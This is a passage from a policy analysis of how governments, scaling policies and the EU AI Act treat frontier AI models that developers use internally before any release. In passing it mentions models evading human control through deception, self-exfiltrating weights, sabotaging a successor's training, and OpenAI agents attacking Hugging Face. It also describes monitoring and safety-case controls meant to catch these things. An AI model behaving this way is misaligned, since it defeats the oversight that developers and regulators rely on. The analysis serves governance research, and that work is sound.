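A developer may never write a system card for a model it keeps in-house. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available, but this is only a partial counterexample because it had released the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that developers write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Companies could keep their existing format and write the card earlier.

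### Executive Order 14110: reports from training onwards

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same week as the Bletchley summit. The order's reporting duties did not depend on a model's release. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023).

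The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons, models that automate powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. The last example is close to what Bostrom feared in 2014.

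Since nobody can measure such dangers before training a model, the order used computing power as an interim test. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take nearly twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

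A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training activities and how it protected them, who owned and held the model's weights and how it secured them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until official testing guidance existed, it had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. Section 4.2 required companies only to report, not to run these tests or to stop using a model that did badly in them.

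Part of this took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to compel developers to report. The law generally keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the government learned or whether it acted on them.

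The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would notify the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also said that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would have applied mainly to models that did not exist yet.

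On this schedule, officials could have known about a model before its developer finished training it, and so before anyone could use it. But the six weeks that Anthropic had Mythos Preview in-house before announcing it would have fallen entirely between two notification dates, 15 January and 15 April. If the model's training passed the threshold, Anthropic should have disclosed the training plan in an earlier notification, and the Bureau could have asked questions then. The rule did not, however, require companies to report that their staff had started using a model.

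### What the order left out

The Bureau did not list companies' operational use of their own models among the topics it planned to ask about, but two of the topics would have allowed it to ask about that use. One covered "activities related to training, developing, or producing" dual-use models, and a strict official could have counted using one model to write the code to train the next as such an activity. The other covered any further information about safety, reliability and risks to national security. The Bureau attributed this last topic to the order, although section 4.2 lists only the other three topics.

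The legal basis may help explain the omission. The Bureau was acting under the Defense Production Act, so it had to justify its questions by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could get good models, whether the models would work reliably, and whether an enemy could disable, steal or misuse them. A software company's use of its own model for research does not fit easily into any of those concerns.

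The administration also presented the order as a measure about release. The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that companies would have to notify the government when training a model, and that this would make AI systems safe "before companies make them public". The order itself directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write red-teaming guidelines "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems". The fact sheet described this as testing "to ensure safety before public release", taking "deployment" in the narrow sense of public release.

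A fact sheet is a press document, and this one may present the benefit that the public would care about most. It has no bearing on what the order legally required, but it shows that release was the natural way to explain AI safety in 2023, even for a rule that applied before release.

Reporters noticed the earlier trigger. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* said it would give the government advance warning of breakthroughs and access to information about some of the most sensitive projects inside the companies.

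President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The Bureau had not yet finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

The next federal order on advanced models, which Trump signed in June 2026, again focused on public release. It asks developers to submit certain models for a voluntary government review 30 days before making them public, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but noted that it stops short of licensing or mandatory clearance. The voluntary review before release thus replaced a mandatory duty that began with training.

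### The Seoul commitments: risk "across the AI lifecycle"

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the American developers that had made the 2023 commitments, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and China's Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

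In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the signatories reaffirmed the White House promises in almost the same words, but they used the one-line versions, which had never mentioned public releases. They also repeated the promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights," again with a focus on theft.

In the new part, companies committed to assess the risks of their most advanced models "across the AI lifecycle", meaning before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and develop or deploy a model further only if the remaining risk was low enough. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

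A promise to stop development can take effect long before release, and on paper this was the strongest commitment of the period. Any ordinary meaning of "lifecycle" also includes internal use. Delaney and colleagues cite the lifecycle passage as evidence that the signatories had recognised misbehaving AI and insiders, the two main threats from internal models. That reading seems generous, because the passage is about when to assess risk and mentions neither threat, and the Seoul text covers insiders only in connection with protecting weights.

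Computer Weekly reported that companies would assess risks at every stage of the lifecycle, but the text calls for assessments before and during training only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. The assessment before deployment has no such qualification, but the text does not define "deploying". If the term includes internal deployment, the companies promised to assess every frontier model before their staff began to rely on it, but if it means release, they could assess the model months after that and still keep their word.

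The companies would also set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". A company could define intolerable risk entirely by what customers might do with a model. The text also allows thresholds that depend on the context of deployment, so a company could set a separate, stricter threshold for in-house research agents.

Even people who took the wording seriously had to work out what it required. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), published eight months after the summit, suggested that before a major training run, companies could tell the public or trusted partners the expected dates, the computing power, the kinds of data, the capabilities they expected and how they would monitor risks during the run. A government with this information would know that a powerful model was coming, but it would need a further report to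 learn which employees or AI agents were using the finished model, and for what.

The companies had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements* identified Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as three developers whose policies already contained the main Seoul elements. A later edition, *Common Elements* (2025), found that such policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Whether these evaluations covered internal use depended on how each company wrote its scaling policy.

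### How far "release-centred" describes the period

The description is accurate for outside testing and public reporting between 2023 and 2024. Companies tested models because they were about to release them, gave the institutes access for the same reason, and published system cards at launch. Almost all public information about a model's safety came through this release process.

Not every instrument focused on public release. The promise to protect model weights applied before release, the executive order's reporting duties started with training, and the Seoul signatories accepted that risk could require them to stop before they had a model to release. Policymakers plainly knew that an unreleased model could be dangerous. When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", they were right about rules on use, but the US government had required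 reports on unreleased models only a year earlier.

The order also suggests that release triggers alone don't explain the neglect of internal use. Its trigger came early enough to cover the whole period of internal use, yet officials did not plan to ask companies what they were doing with their models. With a trigger before release, the government would have learned that a model existed and how it had performed in tests, but not how the developer was using it unless officials also asked.

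## What set off safeguards in the first scaling policies

A scaling policy sets out a developer's own published rules for which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, written by its laboratory Google DeepMind, came out in May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments.

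Under all three policies, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that does well enough crosses a threshold, and the policy may then restrict how the company stores the weights, whether it trains the model further or releases it, and how its own staff use it. The rules on weights and training can apply long before release, so the policies as a whole are not triggered by release. They differ most in how they treat use by the company's own staff.

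### Anthropic counted its own staff as users

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for these signs with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake version of Anthropic's API to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold by passing half of the tasks.

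Refusals did not lower a model's level, because anyone who stole the model could easily train them away. A helpful-only version would therefore have the same level as the version customers used.

Anthropic scheduled its tests by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It would test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if danger began at 60 units, the tests would give warning from 10. A model that triggered no warning at 9 units would next be tested at 36, so the warning would still come well before 60.

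After a warning, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate unless level 3 security was in place for the weights. If a model passed level 3 before that security was finished, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. These rules applied whether or not Anthropic planned to release the model.

Anthropic's rules on use also applied inside the company. Its definition of deployment risk included "misuse by internal users (compromised or malicious)" alongside misuse by customers. A summary table labeled the deployment safeguards "Required for internal/external use", and the level 3 safeguards applied whenever the model produced outputs, "externally or internally".

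At level 3, Anthropic would run the same automatic misuse detection on its staff as on its customers. It would log all internal inputs and outputs of the model, even during training, and keep the logs for at least 30 days. It would monitor the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". World-class experts would also have to red-team the deployment and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

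The order of these steps is slightly unclear, because red-teaming itself produces outputs, so Anthropic could not finish it before the model's first output. The sensible reading is that logging began with the first output and red-teaming had to end before staff used the model for ordinary work.

The level 3 rules had little effect at first because Claude 2 was only at level 2. Level 2 safeguards included a published model card, an acceptable use policy and a way for customers to report dangerous outputs, most of which matter little to an engineer using the model in-house. Skill at AI research did not put a model at level 3. Anthropic mentioned it only in an early guess about level 4, where it also imagined automatically checking all internal use for attempts to change training runs. A model could therefore become very useful for building its successor while the controls on staff stayed the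 same.

### OpenAI had one bar for release and another for development

OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included the ability to do AI research. It would rate a model low, medium, high or critical on each, first without safeguards and then with them. It planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

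OpenAI could deploy a model only if it was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or below. A footnote defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact" and development as activities "to enhance the technology". Internal use is not deployment under this definition. It probably counts as development when engineers use a model to build a better one, but not when the finance department uses it to write reports.

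A model rated high could therefore stay in-house and keep improving, although it could not be released to the public. This gap matters most for autonomy. OpenAI's example of a high autonomy rating was a model that could write a change to the company's code to train a new model, using internal tools and documentation. The risk from such work arises inside the company, where a bar on release has no effect.

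OpenAI did have a security rule that applied earlier. By the time a model's risk without safeguards reached "high", the company had to have security designed to stop anyone from getting around the safeguards by stealing the model. This "might require" limiting access to a named list of people and running the model only in restricted environments. Either step would also limit staff use, but OpenAI proposed them mainly to prevent theft and promised neither.

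The restriction on development was stronger. OpenAI said that by the time a model reached critical, the company would have enough safeguards in place to bring the rating back to high. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. This condition addressed misbehaving systems and applied before release. But only an extraordinarily capable model would be rated critical. In cybersecurity, such a model might find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software project without human help, and in autonomy, it might do AI research entirely by itself or steal its own weights. A model could do a lot of damage inside a company without reaching that level.

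The company had also considered its employees as possible victims. Two of its sample tests for persuasion checked whether a model could talk staff into running code with a hidden backdoor or copying the weights elsewhere. Both tests were only illustrations, with no real results. A high score for persuasion would have led to tighter security and a bar on release, but not to a rule on how employees used the model.

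In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) was still describing the same two bars, in an update for the Paris summit on its voluntary commitments.

### Google DeepMind left the choice of safeguards open

Google called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and set them for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and machine learning research. A model would reach the first research threshold if it could significantly speed up AI research "at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. "Deployed" must include use inside a lab here, so the threshold partly concerned internal use.

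Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It described five security levels for model weights and four safeguard levels for deployment, with both scales starting at zero. Level 2 of the deployment safeguards included some protection against employees misusing a dangerous ability, "such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments". Level 3 called for "Highly restricted and monitored internal use".

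Google DeepMind had not decided which level of safeguards each threshold would require, and listed this as future work. It also left protection against AI systems that act against people to a later version of its policy. If a model set off the warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", which could mean only more precise tests.

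*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the framework for often using the word "aim" and never using "commit". That is a fair description, though Google DeepMind had called the framework exploratory and did not expect to have it working until early 2025. The framework mentioned internal safeguards more directly than OpenAI's did, but it committed the company to very little.

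### A model that staff use for two months

Suppose tests late in training show that a model could help an amateur make a known biological weapon. The company finishes training the model, and staff use it for two months to write software and run experiments. The company then retires the model without releasing it.

The companies defined their thresholds differently. This example assumes that the model reaches level 3 at Anthropic, high at OpenAI, and the threshold for helping amateurs at Google DeepMind, and that the first version of each company's policy is fully in force.

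| Stage | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests give warning during training | Level 3 security, or a pause | Stronger security by the time the model reaches high; training may continue | A response plan, with security at a level still to be chosen |
| Before staff start ordinary work with it | Expert red-teaming and automatic misuse detection | No further step | Depends on the plan |
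| During the two months | Monitoring, with logs kept for at least 30 days | Continued testing and monthly reports to the company's leaders | Monitoring and logging, if the plan includes them |
| If the company wanted to release it | Safeguards for customers as well | Safeguards must first bring the rating down to medium | Suitable safeguards first |

At Anthropic, the two months of staff use would themselves have created duties. OpenAI would have kept its promise about deployment simply by not releasing the model, and its engineers could have spent the whole time using a version that did not refuse requests, provided the weights were secure. Google DeepMind could have logged all, some or none of its staff's use, depending on a plan it had not yet written.

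Outsiders would probably not have found out which of these things happened. Anthropic promised to publish test results "after model deployment where possible", sometimes in the first model card, and to share them promptly with its board. OpenAI's board would have seen the company's reports. Google DeepMind was still exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold.

For a model whose dangerous ability is AI research, however, OpenAI's first policy was arguably the stricter one. Anthropic might have kept such a model at level 2, where staff faced few controls. OpenAI would have rated it at least high for autonomy if it could do open-ended research on the company's own code, and critical if it could do AI research fully on its own. With a critical rating, OpenAI would have needed safeguards to continue developing it.

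### Google's later versions treat research and misuse differently

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a requirement that the company review a safety case before any "large scale internal deployments" of a model that had crossed a research threshold, as well as before its release. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that safeguards have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Google also suggested automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning in "high-stakes internal deployments" where the model might undermine human control, but said this part was only illustrative.

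Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced the term "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment in April. The new term covers use by employees that could enable severe harm, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. Risk is a better test than scale because a small team with the right access can do a great deal. Google also added a lower threshold for models whose stealth and awareness of their situation might let them seriously undermine human control. It will periodically assess the risk from models that reach this threshold, including the risk from high-risk internal use.

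Google treats the hypothetical model that can help make biological weapons very differently. For misuse, it requires deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Staff could therefore use the model for two months without these safeguards, although Google would still protect the weights. Google says background checks, access restrictions and other ordinary controls already deal with misuse by insiders. It may be wrong about that, but it did explicitly consider the internal risk.

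Google must review a model before high-risk internal use if the model's dangerous ability is in research. But one of the research thresholds is hard to apply in time. In 2024 it covered a model that "could" speed up research. Since version 3.0 it has covered one that "has been used to accelerate AI development", speeding up AI progress substantially, so a model can meet it only after staff have used it. Google has an earlier alert threshold, and some models may reach the new threshold for stealth first.

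Tests have also moved closer to release. The 2024 version of Google's policy aimed for tests at set intervals of compute and fine-tuning, while Google now promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment. Google also says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which may catch a dangerous model. But the policy no longer sets a deadline for fully assessing a model that Google doesn't plan to release.

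### Anthropic replaced many of its fixed rules with reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, reorganised the policy around a safety roadmap and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

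By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by the roadmap and the risk reports. It has sections on when the company must write a report, what it may redact, and how outside reviewers get access. The safety levels, which determined the safeguards in 2023, now have an appendix headed "Notes on ASLs".

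If a risk report has to cover the unreleased model, outside reviewers could learn about its two months of internal use, which they had no way to do under the 2023 policy. How soon they could learn depends on when the report is due. But reporting a risk doesn't control it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to log what its engineers did with a level 3 model, and a report can show outsiders whether such logs exist without requiring the company to keep them.

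### OpenAI added a review before internal use

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the distinction between high and critical capability. OpenAI would not deploy a model with high capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reached critical capability, the company also required safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

This version also dealt with misbehaving systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, praised the new version because it "prominently includes risks from misalignment during internal deployment". The 2023 version had only one sentence on alignment, which the commentary found frustrating. But the commentary considered the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also said the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally did not specify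 how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

The 2025 version paid new attention to internal deployment, but public reporting was still tied to release. When OpenAI announced that version, it promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", so the promise did not cover unreleased models.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released to the public, had reached the critical threshold in cybersecurity. Although the assessment was still preliminary, OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. This is good evidence that a capability threshold can restrict a company's own work before release, although OpenAI itself decided when the model was close enough to the threshold to require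 restrictions.

Later that month, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They included a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

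OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model "for practical work". OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments in which the model can use tools to take actions such as running code.

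Under this system, the start of internal use is enough to trigger a review. The hypothetical model would therefore need one before its two months of practical work began, regardless of its dangerous capabilities and whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI had no such requirement in 2023. However, a blog post about company practice is easier to abandon than a formal policy, and this one says only that the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal panel on such risks, "may" look at the decisions.

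The boundary between the first two stages could also matter a great deal. OpenAI says it trains, tests and uses models during research in sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. If an engineer spent the whole two months running experiments with the model in a sandbox, OpenAI could count all of it as research and never carry out the review for internal deployment. The sandbox would still provide some protection, and OpenAI says it relies heavily on monitoring at this stage too. But it also says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not depend on sandboxes alone.

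## "Placing on the market" in the EU AI Act

OpenAI can decide for itself when research with a model ends and internal deployment begins, but in the European Union the law determines a similar boundary. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and since 2 August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. A developer has these duties if it places a model on the EU market. It is unclear whether letting its own staff use the model counts as placing it on the market.

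### A phrase from product law

The phrase "placing on the market" comes from EU law on goods such as toys and machines. A manufacturer's duties begin when it places a product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Before then, it can build and discard prototypes without showing that each one meets the rules. This makes sense for a toy, which cannot hurt a child while it is still in the workshop. The moment of supply is also fairly easy to establish, because it involves a second party.

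Some products are never supplied to anyone else, though. If a factory builds a press for its own workers, a rule that applied only when products were sold would not protect them. EU product law therefore also covers "putting into service". According to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's manual on product rules, this happens when the end user first uses the product in the Union for its intended purpose.

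The AI Act took over both triggers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses the Blue Guide to work out what they mean for AI. Matteo Pistillo, of Apollo Research, also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* with Stix. He favours a reading that covers most internal use, but he calls the question open.

### Different triggers for systems and models

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Claude is a model, for example, while Claude Code is a system.

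| Term | Definition in the Act | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) | First making available on the Union market | Systems and general-purpose models |
| Making available, Article 3(10) | Commercial supply, paid or free, for distribution or use on the Union market | Systems and general-purpose models |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | Supply for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the Union, for the intended purpose | Systems only |

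Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the Union market or put them into service there, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A company that builds an AI system for its own staff in Paris is covered because "putting into service" expressly includes own use. If the company instead gives those staff a general-purpose model, point (a) does not clearly cover it.

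Two further points apply only to AI systems. Point (b) covers deployers (anyone using an AI system under their own authority) who are in the Union. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output in the Union.

Staff nearly always use a model through an AI system, which the Act covers, but the duties on systems depend mostly on what people use them for. The requirements are strict in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and almost nonexistent elsewhere. According to the European Commission, an estimate from when it was drafting the Act put the share of systems without any requirements at 85%. A coding assistant for engineers probably belongs to that group.

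The Act makes the model's provider responsible for addressing dangerous capabilities, with the heaviest duties for models "with systemic risk", the most capable class. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The provider must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. These are the duties that matter most for internal use, so the dispute is about whether they apply before release.

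### The exclusions and Recital 97

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model only until the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads the exclusion as covering work that people do on an unfinished model, not work that a finished model does for them. Recital 25 supports this reading, since a company must comply with the Act once it puts the resulting system into service.

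Article 2(6) excludes systems and models permanently if a developer builds them and puts them into service only for scientific research and development.

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exception makes it harder to argue that the Act covers internal use. Running experiments on a prototype is a research use, but so is having a finished model write training code. If the exception covers both, an unreleased model could do most of a laboratory's research without legally being a general-purpose model.

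Recital 97 narrows the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. On that wording, a company that reserved a model for its researchers might keep the exception, but would lose it if its finance department also used the model.

Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 97 is the one that both sides rely on, because it contains several rules about models:

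- The duties on a general-purpose model should apply once the provider has placed it on the market.
- If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties should not apply to a provider's own model in purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

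### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo builds his main argument on the rule about a provider's own system:

1. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do much useful work inside a company, and the developer supplies these by building the model into a system.
2. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the developer has then also placed the model on the market.
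4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply, even if no customer has ever used the model.

On this reading, the Act covers any model that is part of a working system, so few models used for serious work in-house would fall outside it.

Pistillo also argues that the alternative would be odd because the Act would cover in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on most of the in-house systems it covers. Pistillo also notes that other lawyers regard the rules for general-purpose models as a lighter version of the rules for systems, so lawmakers may have intended some difference.

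Pistillo also argues more broadly that a developer might place a model on the market simply by using it for its own business in the Union. "Making available" requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and he draws an analogy to an EU regulation on deforestation, which defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. But this reading would make "placing on the market" mean nearly the same as "putting into service", and he concedes that courts may reject it for that reason. The ordinary meaning of "market" also suggests more than one party.

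### The contrary reading

The contrary reading rests on the literal text of Article 2(1)(a). Lawmakers included "putting into service" for systems but not for models, so a court should assume the omission was deliberate. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, and under Recital 97 the duties start at that point. Pistillo admits that, on the surface, these passages "seem to leave no doubt".

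His answer depends heavily on the third step, which depends on a recital. He cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can help clarify how to interpret a legal rule. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, he rejects a generous reading of Recital 109 that would exempt any model people merely use for scientific research, because a recital cannot depart from the articles. A developer's lawyers could use that principle against him, arguing that Article 3(10) requires supply on the Union market and that a recital cannot create a supply when the company has supplied nobody.

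A defender of Pistillo's view could reply that Recital 97 only explains what "supply" means. The Act already allows supply to be free of charge and for use rather than distribution, and under Article 3(11) a company can "supply" a system to itself. The recital's exemption for purely internal processes also supports this view, because it would be unnecessary if internal use could never amount to placing on the market. However, the exemption begins with "in any case", so its drafters may have included it only as a precaution.

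Pistillo seems to have the better argument about the recital, but his opponents seem to be on firmer ground with the articles, and a court could reasonably side with either. Even if his argument succeeds, the exemption for purely internal processes might undo much of its effect, since the exemption applies to a provider's own model whether or not the model is part of a system. He mentions the exemption only in a footnote.

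### The Commission's interpretation

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so its interpretation matters even though it does not bind the courts. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Commission Q&A written while the accompanying code of practice was still in draft, lists three conditions for the exemption for internal use. The company must use the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk.

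Pistillo's footnote quotes the exemption but omits the condition about systemic risk, which would greatly help his case because it removes the exemption for the most capable models. The Commission's answer implies that if a developer builds such a model into a system and puts that system into service in the Union, the model is on the market, even if the developer uses it only internally.

The European Commission's later *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address internal use less directly, in a list of examples of placing a model on the market. Most of the examples are familiar forms of release, such as an API, a download or a chatbot. The last is a model that a company uses for "internal processes" that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

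Pistillo cites this example to support his broader argument, but he quotes only the words "internal processes", and the full example is much narrower. It confirms that a company can place a model on the market without releasing it. It doesn't mention systemic risk, so a developer might argue that the European Commission had dropped that condition. However, the guidelines repeat Recital 97's rule about a provider's own system as an additional case. The Commission later wrote on its AI Act help desk that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least if" it is essential to a product or service or affects rights. The words "at least" allow for other cases, such as models with systemic risk, but don't confirm them.

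None of this guidance defines "essential". Engineers could in principle write training code by hand, which suggests that using a model for it is a convenience. But Anthropic reports that Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a developer that relies on a model that heavily might be unable to ship its next product on time without it. A regulator could call such a model essential, and the developer could reply that its engineers can still do the work more slowly.

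The condition about rights is easier to apply. Kwon and Casper give the example of an unreleased model that analyses users' private data. This use plausibly affects those users' rights, so the Commission could treat the model as on the market if any of the users were in the Union.

### Three cases

Suppose a developer has trained a new model using more than 10^25 operations, has not released any version of it, and has built it into a tool that writes training code.

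| Case | Contrary reading | Pistillo's reading | European Commission's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in Paris use the tool | No model duties before release | Model duties apply from first use | Model duties probably apply |
| Staff use the tool only in California | No model duties | The system may be covered if its output goes to the EU | Model duties possible if the use is essential to a service sold in the EU |
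| The developer built the model solely for scientific research | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

**Use in the EU.** The Paris case satisfies every step of Pistillo's argument. The developer has put a system containing its own general-purpose model into service for its own use in the Union. The exemption for internal processes does not apply, at least on the Commission's three-part version, because the model is classed as posing systemic risk. Article 2(8) no longer applies once staff are using the finished tool.

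The developer's best defence is probably to claim under Article 3(63) that its staff use the model only for research and development before it is placed on the market, so it does not yet count as a general-purpose model. Pistillo would answer that putting the tool into service itself placed the model on the market.

If the Act does apply, the developer must test the model and reduce its risks while staff are using it. The European Commission counts the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as a serious incident, so if the model copied its own weights out of the company, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days.

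If all of a developer's staff work in California, the developer has not used the system in the EU or made the model available there, so Pistillo's main argument fails at its second step. This may be the most common case, because many leading developers are American.

Point (c) of Article 2(1) might still bring an in-house system within the Act. Pistillo imagines a foreign developer that runs an in-house research system abroad and sends the results to colleagues in the EU, who use them. But point (c) mentions only systems, not models, and the developer still has not put this system into service in the Union, so Recital 97 gives no obvious reason to treat the model as on the market. The developer would be within the Act's scope but have almost no obligations under it.

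The Commission's test for internal processes might reach further, because its help-desk answer refers to products and services for third parties "on the Union market". The test therefore depends on where the customers are. If the Californian staff used the unreleased model to run a service for European customers, the Commission could argue that they had placed it on the Union market. The test is harder to apply if they used the model to write code for training a future model, because that product does not exist yet.

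Treating staff use in Paris differently from staff use in California gives developers an incentive to withhold new models from their European staff. A company could avoid the model duties by doing so until release, while letting its other staff use the model. The risk that the model would sabotage its successor's training would be about the same, and European customers might later use that successor.

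Article 2(6) excludes models built solely for research from the Act. The exclusion applies even to systemic-risk models, because the special treatment of their internal use comes from a recital, which cannot override an article. Deciding which models qualify is difficult.

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production, and can run at the scale of a factory.

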